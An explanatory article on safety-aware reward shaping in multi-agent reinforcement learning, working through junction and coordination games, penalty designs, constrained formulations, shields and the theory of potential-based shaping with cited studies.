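# Safety-aware reward shaping in multi-agent reinforcement learning

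## What is safety-aware reward shaping, and when is joint behaviour unsafe?

Safety-aware reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The designer adds a term to the reward that penalises danger or rewards caution, hoping that the agent will learn to be careful while it learns its task. There is less reason to expect this when several agents learn at once, because the danger may come from a combination of their actions rather than from any single action.

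An unsafe joint action is a combination of actions, one per agent, that causes harm even though each action might be harmless alone. For example, when two cars meet at a junction, either can safely drive on if the other gives way, but they crash if both drive on. Looking at one car is therefore not enough to label "drive on" as safe or unsafe. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) also uses an intersection to illustrate that whether a collision happens depends on what every agent there does.

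Multi-agent systems need joint safety in addition to the individual safety of each agent. A car that leaves an empty road, for example, fails individually, and *Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2020) splits safety into an individual and a joint part. Checking agents in pairs is not enough to establish joint safety. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) describes three agents placed so that any two could avoid a collision if the third were absent. With all three present, they come too close despite trying to keep clear, because avoiding one neighbour conflicts with avoiding the other. Finding the safe positions requires modelling all three together, which quickly becomes computationally hard.

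### The junction as a game

The usual model for such situations is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. Several agents act in a shared state. At each step, their actions make up the joint action, and the state and joint action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward that each agent receives. An agent's policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action, given what the agent has observed. A joint policy consists of one policy per agent.

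Each agent tries to maximise its expected return, the sum of its rewards over time with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, affects safety because it determines how much weight the agent gives to future harm. With γ = 0.9, a crash ten steps ahead counts only about 35% as much as a crash now.

Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put numbers on something very close to the junction. In the game of Chicken, two vehicles on a collision course each either stay on course or leave it. Relabelled for the junction, the rewards (car 1 first, car 2 second) are:

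| | Car 2 drives on | Car 2 gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 drives on** | 0, 0 (crash) | 7, 2 |
| **Car 1 gives way** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

The best policy for car 1 depends on what car 2 does, so neither car has a best policy in isolation. Game theorists look instead for a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. This game has three. In two of them, one car drives on and the other gives way. In the third, each car independently drives on with probability 1/3 and expects a reward of about 4.66. The cars then crash one time in nine, yet neither can gain by changing only its own policy. Both cars giving way, for a reward of 6 each, is not an equilibrium because either car would gain 1 by driving on.

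How the agents learn also varies. An independent learner uses only its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. A designer can instead train one central policy over joint actions, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents (three robots with six actions each have 216), and cars on a public road cannot rely on a link to a central controller. A common compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution, which *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) describes as sharing information among the agents during training and then having each act on its own observations. Such a method can detect during training that the cars' combined actions caused the crash, but each car still chooses separately at the junction.

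### The safety term, and two other devices

Reward shaping changes the numbers from which the agents learn. Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, write the additive form for agent i as

shaped Rᵢ(s, a, s′) = Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + Fᵢ(s, a, s′)

where s is the current state, a the joint action, s′ the next state, Rᵢ the task reward and Fᵢ the shaping term. If the designer means Fᵢ to discourage unsafe behaviour, it is a safety term. Because the formula takes in the whole joint action, the term can target the combination: at the junction, Fᵢ could be −7 when both cars drive on and 0 otherwise. That is the ideal case. In practice, the shaping term that Abboud and Gal use depends only on each agent's local observations and actions, and a safety term with that restriction can respond to a crash only if the crash shows up in what the agent itself observes.

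*Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a typical example. Agents move across a grid towards a target. An agent earns 10 when it first reaches the target, and at every step before that it loses 1 plus its distance from the target. The safety-aware version also subtracts a fixed amount whenever an agent shares a cell with another, except at the target. The paper accurately describes this as a soft constraint, since the penalty discourages collisions but does not prevent them.

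*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that in older research, "safe" shaping usually means shaping that is guaranteed not to harm learning, often because the same policies remain optimal with and without it. The best-known example is potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. This guarantee does not cover harm to people or property. Someone who adds a collision penalty often does so to change which policies are optimal.

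A designer can also leave the reward alone and place a limit on a separately measured cost. In a constrained Markov game, as Alatur and colleagues define it, a joint policy is feasible if its expected total cost stays within the limit:

expected sum of c(s, a) ≤ α

Here c is the cost at each step and α the cost limit. An equilibrium is a feasible joint policy in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy while respecting the limit. This constrained formulation is formally close to reward shaping, since subtracting the cost, multiplied by a penalty weight λ, from each agent's reward gives the shaped reward r − λc. Lagrangian methods adjust λ during training. In practice, a designer who sets a limit specifies how much harm is tolerable, while one who sets a penalty specifies only how much reward agents lose for causing harm, so the amount of harm depends on what they gain from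 it.

In *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, Du, Gou and Cai (2025) trained two agents to reach their goals among two obstacles, counting collisions as the cost. They set the cost limit α to 1 in one run and 6 in another, with episodes of 100 steps. In each run the average cost gradually settled around the limit, so even α = 1 still allows about one collision per episode.

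The remaining device, a shield, checks an agent's chosen action before execution and replaces it if it would be unsafe, either with a default or with the closest safe action. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that with several agents, one central shield can check the joint action, or each agent can have its own shield. In theory, shielding prevents all violations, but the shield needs something a learning agent lacks, such as a model of the dynamics, a set of states already known to be safe, or an outside supervisor.

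In an early single-agent comparison, *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) tested the best of several reward penalties against a layer that corrected actions, on two simulated control tasks. The penalty improved results on both, but only the correcting layer kept accumulated violations at zero. Designers now also combine the two approaches. *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology* (2026) penalises agents for collisions and also screens their actions. A good safety record in such a system is weak evidence for the penalty, because the screen may have prevented most of the collisions. The subject here is the reward term, with limits and shields included for comparison.

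### Three claims about a safety term

Someone who says that a safety term "makes the agents safe" could mean any of three things:

1. **Optimality:** with the term in place, the highest-scoring behaviour is safe.
2. **Equilibrium:** with the term in place, no unsafe Nash equilibrium remains.
3. **Learning:** agents in training actually reach the safe outcome.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) proves the optimality claim for a single agent. It models an unsafe state as a trap, in which the agent receives −C at every step for ever. If C is large enough, and the agent can stay safe indefinitely once it is in a safe state, then every safe action is worth more than every unsafe one, so an optimal policy always takes safe actions. Du and colleagues argue that penalties can conflict with the rewards for the task, so that even the optimal policy need not be safe.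 This can be consistent with the theorem, because both of its conditions may fail when somebody picks a collision penalty by hand.

The junction shows why optimality is not enough. There the claim holds even without a safety term, because a crash gives the two cars a total reward of 0, while every other outcome gives them 9 or 12. The game nevertheless has an equilibrium in which both cars randomise and crash one time in nine. Adding the penalty of 7 to each car for a crash does not change the two equilibria in which one car gives way. In the randomising equilibrium, each car now drives on with probability 1/10 (both actions then have an expected reward of 5.6), so the crash rate falls to one in a hundred, but the unsafe equilibrium still exists.

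Whether learners would ever settle on that equilibrium is a question for the learning claim, which neither of the other two answers.

### Why several learners are harder than one

A single agent learning in a fixed environment has a fixed target, but when several agents learn together, each agent's environment changes as the others learn. At the junction (without the penalty), if both cars begin by choosing at random, driving on has an expected reward of 3.5 and giving way 4, so both cars learn to give way more often. Once each drives on only a tenth of the time, driving on has an expected reward of 6.3 and giving way only 5.6, so both learn to drive on more often. The road and the reward function are the same throughout, but the better action changes because the other car's behaviour has changed.

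Researchers call this non-stationarity, and it undermines the usual guarantees that learning will converge. Albrecht and colleagues report an analysis of independent Q-learning, a simple method in which each agent keeps a running estimate of the value of its own actions. Even in an idealised version with infinitesimally small learning steps, agents in the class of games that includes Chicken reach a Nash equilibrium only under certain conditions. The convergence theorems known when their textbook appeared applied only to restricted kinds of games, and mostly to specific algorithms.

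Agents can also settle on an equilibrium that is worse for all of them. Christianos and colleagues illustrate this with the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each choose a stag or a hare. If both choose the stag, they get 4 each, and if both choose the hare, they get 2 each. If only one chooses the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. Both-stag and both-hare are equilibria, and both hunters prefer both-stag. But early in training, when the partner's choice is close to a coin flip, the expected reward is about 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 for the stag and 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5 for the hare. Each hunter shifts towards the hare, which makes the stag a worse choice for the other, until both hunt hares. The stag is the better choice only when the partner picks it more than two-thirds of the time.

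Some manoeuvres are safe only if every agent takes part, just as hunting the stag succeeds only if everyone joins in. The agents may then never find the safe outcome, even if a safety term makes it an equilibrium and the best one for every agent. Christianos and colleagues propose that each agent learn as if the others will do their part in the outcome that is best for that agent. They designed this for games in which the same outcomes are best for all agents. The junction is not such a game, because each car does best when it is the one that drives on.

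### Safety during training and safety afterwards

A designer also has to decide whether agents must be safe while they learn or only once training is over. Albrecht and colleagues list a more general version of this decision among the basic choices in setting up a learning problem: whether performance during learning matters, or only the final policies. The choice matters a great deal for a safety term because agents typically do not know their reward function in advance and experience it only through the rewards they receive. They therefore learn nothing from a penalty for crashing until one of them crashes. In a simulator, a crash wastes only computing time, so a designer can reasonably ignore crashes during training and judge the finished policy. That is not reasonable when agents learn on real roads. A method can do well on total violations over training and badly on the violation rate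 of the finished policy, or the reverse.

Guarantees that cover the training period exist, at a price. The method of Alatur and colleagues starts from a joint policy that already respects the cost limits and changes one agent's policy at a time. If the agents can query a simulator at will, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on the number of samples by roughly 8. If they must explore safely without one, the factor is about 32, and the guarantee needs further assumptions. (The two cases differ in the simulator as well as in the safety requirement, so the gap is not purely the price of caution.)

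A shield is more practical, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* suggests using one early in training and lifting it gradually as the agents' own policies become safe. But if the shield blocks every crash, a crash penalty never applies and the agents learn nothing from it, unless the designer also penalises them for the actions that the shield replaces.

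## How are safety terms written into the rewards of several agents?

The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for an event, like the 7 points that each car at the junction loses when both drive on. Other terms grow as agents approach danger, follow from a written specification, come from a language model that reads rules in plain English, or depend on what other agents can still achieve. These terms differ in what the designer must measure during training and in whether they respond to the joint action or only to one agent's behaviour.

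### A fixed penalty for an event

The grid world described earlier, from *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses this form everywhere except at the target:

penalty = −r_collision if the agent shares a cell with another, and 0 otherwise

where r_collision is a positive constant. The simulator needs only the agents' positions, so the term is cheap to compute. It also responds to the joint action, since moving into a cell costs extra only if another agent ends up there too.

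However, the agents may not be able to make much use of this penalty, because each one chooses its moves from its own position alone. It cannot see another agent coming and can only learn routes that tend to avoid the others. The penalty also misses some collisions, such as when two agents swap neighbouring cells, because it compares positions only once per step. The paper reports that the agents' total score approached the best possible score with the penalty, but a total score does not measure how often they collided.

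*Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks* (2026) uses a similar term for agents that move between the nodes of a network. An agent that shares a node with another scores −3, multiplied by a weight of 0.05, so the collision lowers its reward by only 0.15. Larger weights made training unstable, according to the paper. The size of the penalty was therefore limited by training stability and may have little to do with how bad a collision would be.

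A fixed penalty also leaves out near misses, so an agent that misses another by a centimetre scores the same as one that stays far away.

### A penalty that grows with danger

Graded penalties take near misses into account. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, compared three of them on a simulated four-way junction. The simplest depends on the distance d between two cars:

penalty = −max(0, (D − d)/D)

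The penalty starts when the distance between the cars falls to the threshold D, and it reaches −1 when they touch. Another version uses the time to collision, which is how long the cars would take to hit each other at their current speeds and directions.

Neither version depends directly on what the cars are doing to avoid a crash. Two cars 3 metres apart receive the same distance penalty whether they are closing in or separating. The time to collision takes speed into account, but it does not account for whether one of the cars is braking.

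Xu and Alrifaee's own term borrows from control engineering. A control barrier function is a number h that stays at or above zero as long as the system is safe. Here h is the gap between two cars, and the barrier condition limits how fast it may shrink. The gap may close quickly while it is large, but only slowly once it is small. From the cars' positions, speeds and chosen actions, a program computes

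ψ = (predicted change in h over the next step) + g(h)

where g(h) is the shrinkage allowed at the current gap. If ψ is negative, the cars are closing in too fast, and

penalty = −min(1, −ψ/ψ₀)

where ψ₀ is the violation at which the penalty reaches its maximum. Because ψ includes the acceleration and steering of both cars, this term depends directly on the joint action. If one car brakes hard enough, the other can drive on and neither loses anything, which is close to what the junction rule requires. The cost is that the designer needs a model of how the cars move, as well as every car's state and action during training.

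To compare the three terms, Xu and Alrifaee scored each trained policy by adding 1 point each time a car reached its exit and subtracting 1 for each collision and a small amount for uncomfortable driving. Averaged over all the settings they tried, the barrier term scored 7.2 in a one-minute run, against −2.3 for time to collision and −2.8 for distance. With each term at its best setting, the barrier term scored 8.5, time to collision 7.7 and distance 4.5. Much of the barrier term's advantage over time to collision therefore comes from needing less tuning. The best settings for these two terms were at the edge of the ranges tested, so a wider search could change the gap. Because the score combines collisions with the number of cars reaching their exits, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes.

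Xu and Alrifaee average a car's penalties over all the other cars, then average the result with two penalties for the road's edges. The penalty for closing in on any one car therefore shrinks as traffic grows. With five cars, a car that closes in dangerously on just one other loses at most 1/12 of a point (about 0.083) per step, but it can earn up to 0.1 in the same step by driving at full speed.

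In a later paper from the same group, *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) penalise each car for its worst violation instead of the average, and apply the penalty to both cars in a pair. They also object that a one-step condition produces a penalty only when a violation is imminent, when it may be too late to brake. They instead predict what would happen if every car braked to a standstill along its route, and use the smallest gap in that prediction. An action then incurs a penalty as soon as braking afterwards would no longer keep the cars safe.

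This also deals with the three-agent problem described earlier, in which avoiding one neighbour conflicts with avoiding another. The predicted braking is a single plan for all the cars, so if every pair stays apart while everyone brakes, the whole group can avoid collisions by braking. In training, collisions fell rapidly within the first 80 of 500 iterations. Xu and colleagues nevertheless add a shield when the cars are deployed.

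### One near miss, scored three ways

Suppose two cars approach the junction and neither gives way. A program measures the gap between them every 0.2 seconds. In one run, the gaps are 6, 4, 2, 1, 3 and 5 metres. In another, they are 6, 4, 2 and 0 metres, and the crash ends the run. Each penalty below has a maximum of 7 per step, to match the earlier crash penalty, and the totals ignore discounting.

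The event penalty takes 7 points from each car if the gap is 0. The distance penalty starts at 5 metres, so a gap of 2 metres gives a penalty of 7 × (5 − 2)/5 = 4.2. The barrier penalty applies when the gap shrinks by more than a fifth in one step. If the gap shrinks from 4 metres to 2, it falls 1.2 metres short of the 3.2 metres allowed. The penalty divides this shortfall by 4 metres, the most the gap could shrink in one step if both cars had a top speed of 10 metres per second, which gives 7 × 1.2/4 = 2.1.

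| | Near miss | Crash |
|---|---|---|
| **Event penalty** | 0 | −7 |
| **Distance penalty** | −14 | −12.6 |
| **Barrier penalty** | −4.55 | −6.3 |

The event penalty gives the cars no reason to avoid repeating the near miss. The distance penalty does, but it penalizes the near miss more than the crash, because a crash ends the run and stops the penalties. The barrier penalty correctly penalizes the crash more here, partly because the cars lose nothing while they are separating.

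Adding the event penalty to the distance penalty solves the problem, because the crash then incurs a penalty of 19.6. Xu and Alrifaee's training reward had no separate penalty for a crash, and a crash sent both cars back to an entry to restart, so the same reversal could have occurred there. This may be one reason the distance penalty did so badly, although they did not test this.

### Terms translated from a specification

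Most real systems have rules besides avoiding crashes. In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2021) translated a list of requirements for a simulated factory into reward terms and measured the effect of each. The factory is a 5 × 5 grid of machines with up to eight agents. Each agent carries an item from an entrance on the left to an exit on the right, stopping at suitable machines for four tasks. Most cells have room for only one agent, so the agents easily get in each other's way.

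The main requirement is to finish all the items quickly. Agents should also use only the machines they need, stay on the marked paths, avoid collisions, and freeze while an emergency signal is on. Breaking one of these rules usually gains an agent nothing. Using the wrong machine leaves the item unchanged, and an agent that tries to leave the path or enter a full cell stays where it is. But an agent that ignores the emergency signal finishes sooner.

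The simulator counts each kind of event, and every new event changes the reward by a fixed amount. Ritz and colleagues express this as the change in a potential, but they drop the separate task reward and do not discount the potential, so in practice their safety terms are event penalties. They compared seven reward schemes:

| Scheme | Item completed | Task finished | Each step | Machine use | Path violation | Collision | Emergency violation |
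|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **r0** | +5 | | −0.1 | | | | |
| **r1** | | +1 | −0.1 | | | | |
| **r2** | | +1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | | | |
| **r3** | | +1 | −0.1 | | −0.1 | | |
| **r4** | | +1 | −0.1 | | | −0.4 | |
| **r5** | | +1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −1 |
| **rx** | | +1 | −0.1 | 0, later −0.2 | −0.1 | 0, later −0.4 | 0, later −1 |

Training four independent learners failed under r0, whose only positive reward comes when an item is complete. Under r1, which rewards each task, the agents learned to finish. Ritz and colleagues conclude that the task reward partly covers some of the other requirements. This makes sense because a blocked move or a visit to the wrong machine wastes a step. But none of the requirements could safely be left out, since agents trained on r1 still broke rules at the end of training.

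When the penalties were applied separately, a small one was enough to minimise path violations and did not slow the agents down. Collisions needed a larger penalty, which slowed learning only when it was very large. Penalising machine use reduced visits to the wrong machines, but the agents then took more steps to finish. The formula counts every machine used, so the penalty seems to apply to correct visits too, which may explain the extra steps. With all the terms together (r5), the four agents broke far fewer rules and finished as quickly as before.

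With eight agents, r5 still reduced violations but made the agents slower under all three learning algorithms tested. The rx scheme avoids some of this slowdown by starting with the basic task and adding the other penalties partway through training. Independent learners trained with rx ended with almost as few violations as with r5 and finished about as fast as with r1. The scheme worked less well for the two algorithms that learn from a shared team reward. With one of them, VDN, adding the penalties partway through disrupted learning, and the agents were only slightly faster than with r5.

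The conflict between safety and finishing the task was clearest with the emergency signal. Six agents trained on r5 learned to obey the signal but failed to finish their work within the 50 steps allowed, a failure that a count of violations alone would have missed. Agents trained on rx obeyed the signal and finished in time.

Ritz and colleagues translated their requirements by hand. Temporal logic allows a program to do much of the translation. It adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, so the junction rule becomes:

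always not (car 1 in the junction and car 2 in the junction)

A program can compile such a formula into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks whether the agents have satisfied or broken the rule so far. The designer must supply a detector for each basic fact, such as whether car 1 is in the junction. This rule captures the joint outcome because it depends on where both cars are. Two parked cars would satisfy it, so the specification must also require each car to cross eventually.

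ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2022), in *Logic-based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used formulas of this kind to shape a team's rewards through a partly centralised system. They report encouraging results compared with independent learners without the shaping. Their system registers progress only when the agents reach certain transitions in the automaton, and they suggest finding a finer measure of progress. *Guiding Multi-agent Multi-task Reinforcement Learning by a Hierarchical Framework* (2024) also bases rewards on whether the agents satisfy a formula, and each agent learns its own sub-goals.

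A logical rule can also produce a graded reward. *Distributed Control using Reinforcement Learning with Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping* (2022) adds two shaping terms based on the state of the automaton and on robustness, a measure of how much a team satisfies or breaks a formula. For the rule "always stay at least 2 metres apart", robustness is the smallest gap in the run minus 2, so the near miss above would score −1 and the crash −2. The score depends only on the worst moment, not on how long the cars stayed too close.

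### Costs inferred from rules in plain language

A temporal-logic rule still requires somebody who can write temporal logic. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, instead start from an ordinary sentence, such as an instruction to avoid collisions and blue hazard zones. Their method, SMALL, first has a language model condense the rule. A hand-written program then describes in words what each agent observes at each step, and a text encoder measures how closely this description matches the rule. A small language model also judges whether the agent is breaking the rule. The cost for agent i is

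cᵢ = vᵢ × max(0, match between rule and observation)

where vᵢ is 1 if the model finds a violation and 0 otherwise. Training subtracts the total cost of all the agents, multiplied by a penalty weight λ, from the team's reward.

Nobody has to write a cost function or count violations during training, but the program has to describe everything the rule depends on. Each agent's cost comes from its own description, so the cost reflects only what that agent observes of the joint action.

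To test the method, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called LaMaSafe. It contains a grid with hazards such as lava and water, a task in which simulated robots move among obstacles, and a motorway with five learning cars and five others, with rules from the UK Highway Code. The table gives their results for two four-legged robots in an easy layout, averaged over three training runs. HAPPO is the standard multi-agent algorithm that this version of SMALL builds on. The cost counts actual violations, which the agents never receive as a training signal.

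| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **HAPPO** | 12.5 ± 2.4 | 22.4 ± 4.0 |
| **HAPPO with SMALL** | 11.6 ± 2.1 | 5.8 ± 4.2 |
| **SMALL, random numbers in place of the rule** | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 34.5 ± 5.8 |
| **SMALL, without the violation judgement** | 5.1 ± 1.5 | 4.8 ± 1.1 |

SMALL cut violations by about three-quarters and reduced the reward by about 7%. Replacing the encoded rule with random numbers made violations more common than in plain HAPPO, so the content of the rule matters. Removing the violation judgement made the agents too cautious, presumably because a scene can closely match a rule about hazards without anyone breaking it. SMALL also reduced violations on the motorway, with rewards about 10–15% lower in some cases.

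Plain HAPPO receives the encoded rule as an input but no penalty for breaking it, so the experiment compares a cost inferred from language with no cost at all. It does not show how close SMALL comes to a good cost function written by hand. The benchmark mostly tests rules about single agents or pairs, and the paper's 2024 preprint lists larger teams and ambiguous or conflicting rules as future work.

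### Terms that count other agents' returns

All of these terms require somebody to say what counts as dangerous. A designer who cannot list every danger can instead make an agent's reward depend on how well other agents can do afterwards. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, multiply the agent's own reward r₁ by a weight w₁ at every step, and at the final step add a term for the others:

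final reward = w₁r₁ + γw₂ Σ P(V) V(s′)

Here s′ is the state in which the agent leaves the environment, V(s′) is the return another agent could expect from there, and P(V) is the probability that V is the right estimate. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call w₁ and w₂ "caring coefficients". They also tried using the lowest V instead of the average, and capping each V at its value in the starting state, so the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off but gains none for leaving them better off.

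In a simulated kitchen, an agent with the ordinary reward left the fridge open, which spoiled the next cook's ingredients. With the added reward term, it took one extra step to close the door. When the next cook had an allergy, it took two steps to disinfect the kitchen, although it had no allergy itself. The designer didn't have to write penalties for open fridges or allergens, but did need to know the next cook's abilities and goals. A wrong estimate of these could make the agent's behaviour harmful.

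Giving more weight to others' welfare does not always make them better off as a group. In one example, an agent with a weight of 10 on a neighbour's welfare gave up 50 points to build a fence around the neighbour's garden, which forced a third agent to take a longer route. The term can also give an agent an incentive never to finish, because the agent is penalised for the harm it has caused only when it finishes. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy finishes if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish.

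Their setting avoids the main difficulty of the junction. Only one agent learns, and the others follow fixed policies and act after it has left, so the term depends on the result of one agent's actions. At the junction, both cars act and learn at the same time, so a designer's estimate of the other car's expected return would soon be out of date.

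## Can shaping that leaves the equilibria unchanged make agents safer?

Most of the terms described so far can change which behaviour scores best, for better or worse. Potential-based shaping cannot. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this term to the reward whenever the agents move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the same discount factor as in the agents' returns. If the designer gives a high potential to states where the cars are far apart, a car gains reward as the gap opens and loses reward as it closes.

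### Why the equilibria stay the same

Suppose the agents pass through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. With discounting, the shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and so does every later potential. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only the first potential is left:

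shaped return = task return − Φ(s₀)

If the starting state has a potential of 10, shaping lowers the return of every possible run by exactly 10, so the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for a single agent in 1999.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to several agents:

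1. Hold the policies of all agents except one fixed.
2. Whatever policy the remaining agent chooses, shaping lowers its return by the same amount, the potential of the starting state.
3. The agent's policies therefore keep their order from best to worst, and its best responses to the others stay the same.
4. Every agent in a Nash equilibrium plays a best response, so the shaped game has exactly the same equilibria as the original.

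Each agent can have its own potential function, and some agents can have none.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the same result in a different way and added a converse. If a shaping term depends on the current and next states but is not potential-based, then for some transition probabilities and task rewards, the shaped game may have an equilibrium that is not an equilibrium of the original.

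The proof uses a small game in which only one agent's choice matters. That agent can go from s₁ straight to s₃ or take a detour through s₂. Suppose there is no discounting, and the task gives a reward of 2 for the direct route and 0 for the detour. The agent should then go straight to s₃. If a designer adds a bonus of 4 for moving from s₁ to s₂ and nothing elsewhere, the detour yields 4 and the direct route still yields 2, so the detour becomes the better choice. Potential-based shaping would have added the same total to both routes.

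The converse establishes only that some such game exists. The crash penalty at the junction is not potential-based, yet it altered only one of the three equilibria. With such a penalty, the equilibria may stay the same, but the designer has no guarantee that they will.

### What happens to an unsafe equilibrium

Potential-based shaping preserves unsafe equilibria as well as safe ones. In the junction's randomising equilibrium, the crash penalty cut the crash rate from one in nine to one in a hundred, but potential-based shaping leaves it at one in nine, whatever the potentials. This shaping also can't turn "both give way" into an equilibrium.

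A designer cannot get around this by giving the crash itself a very low potential, because the cars recover the penalty when they leave the crash state. Suppose the crash state has a potential of −7, every other state has 0, and γ is 0.9. The cars lose 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 when they crash. On the next step they leave the crash state and gain 7, which is worth 6.3 after discounting.

Potential-based shaping therefore cannot make safe behaviour optimal if it was not already, and it cannot remove an unsafe equilibrium. It can only affect what agents learn, including which existing equilibrium they reach.

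Devlin and Kudenko show that an agent using Q-learning with fixed potentials behaves exactly like an unshaped agent whose value estimates start higher by Φ(s) in each state. This holds if the agent chooses actions by comparing their estimated values, as most such agents do. The potentials therefore work like a first guess about which states are good. A single agent that starts with a bad guess eventually corrects it and only loses time. With several agents, one agent's early choices change what the others experience, and the group may settle on a different equilibrium before the agents correct the guess.

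### The coordination game

Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game for two agents, each with two actions, a and b. The first agent's opening action takes both agents to either a safe state or a risky one. From the safe state, they get +9 whatever they do next. From the risky state, they get +10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they choose different ones. The equilibria are to take the safe route, or to take the risky route and match on a or on b. Ending up at −10 is not an equilibrium, because the first agent could have chosen the safe route instead.

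Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of independent Q-learners for 100,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 100 times. They tested one potential function that encouraged the agents to match and another that encouraged them to mismatch. They also tested bonuses that were not potential-based, which agents received for entering certain states. The table gives the potentials or bonuses and the result. States not listed have a value of 0.

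| Shaping | Start | Risky state | +10 state | −10 state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | – | – | – | +10 in 72% of runs |
| **Good potential** | 5 | 10 | 15 | 0 | +10 in 100% of runs |
| **Bad potential** | 5 | 10 | 0 | 15 | +10 in 0% of runs; agents settled on +9 |
| **Ordinary bonuses** | 5 | 10 | 0 | 30 | Agents settled on −10 |

The bad potential favoured the −10 state, but the agents never settled there, just as the theorem implies. Both potentials also sped up learning. After 2,000 episodes, agents with the good potential were more likely to get +10 than unshaped agents were at any point in training. Agents with the bad potential settled on the safe route after about 10,000 episodes, while unshaped agents took 29,000 to settle.

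The ordinary bonuses changed the game itself. Mismatching now earned 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, compared with 10 + 10 = 20 for matching and 9 for the safe route (leaving out the 5 that every route earns). However, the bonus for the −10 state was twice the size of the bad potential. With a bonus of 15, mismatching in the risky state would have earned 5 and matching 10, so the −10 outcome would not have been an equilibrium; the bonus had to exceed 20 for that.

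If the −10 outcome is a crash, the "bad" potential arguably produced the safer behaviour. Agents on the safe route can't crash, whereas agents that match in the risky state crash if either deviates. The first agent gains from the risky route only if the two match more than 95% of the time, since 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, the safe route's payoff. Devlin and Kudenko judged the potentials by the agents' final payoffs, but a designer who cares more about avoiding crashes might choose differently.

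The designer could make that choice only because the game already had a safe equilibrium. The experiment also provides little evidence about safety during training, because the reported results cover the behaviour agents settled on and omit the total number of crashes before then.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may not know good potentials in advance, so some methods estimate them while the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the equilibria still stay the same if the shaping term uses each state's potential at the time the agents reached it:

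F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times of arrival at s and s′. The potentials cancel as before, because the amount subtracted when the agents leave a state is the amount added when they arrived. This makes the record-keeping important. Suppose a car enters a state with a potential of 10, and the potential drops to 0 before the car leaves. If the program subtracts the new value instead of the old one, the car keeps the 10 points and the guarantee fails.

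Some researchers had believed that an agent's behavior cannot settle until the potentials stop changing. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze, where a single agent received a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time it entered a state. The agent still learned the shortest route of 41 steps, though more slowly than without shaping.

They then repeated the coordination game with a safe payoff of +5 and only 500 episodes. Unshaped agents learned to get +10 less than 10% of the time. Agents with random potentials did so more often, even when the potentials strongly favoured the −10 state, and they never settled on −10. The random potentials contained no useful advice, so the improvement must have come from how they changed the agents' exploration. The same effect may not occur in other games.

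These proofs concern the game and do not guarantee that a modern training system will find an equilibrium. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines when such guarantees still hold given features of current systems, such as buffers that store old experience for reuse. According to the survey, it is unresolved how the speed at which the shaping changes relates to how stably agents learn.

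### The end of an episode

The sum above assumes that the run goes on for ever. If an episode ends after N steps, one more potential is left over:

total shaping = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The extra term depends on where the episode ends, so agents could gain by finishing in a high-potential state. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues require every terminal state to have zero potential. Grześ (2017) extended the proof to episodes that end after a set number of steps, as Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

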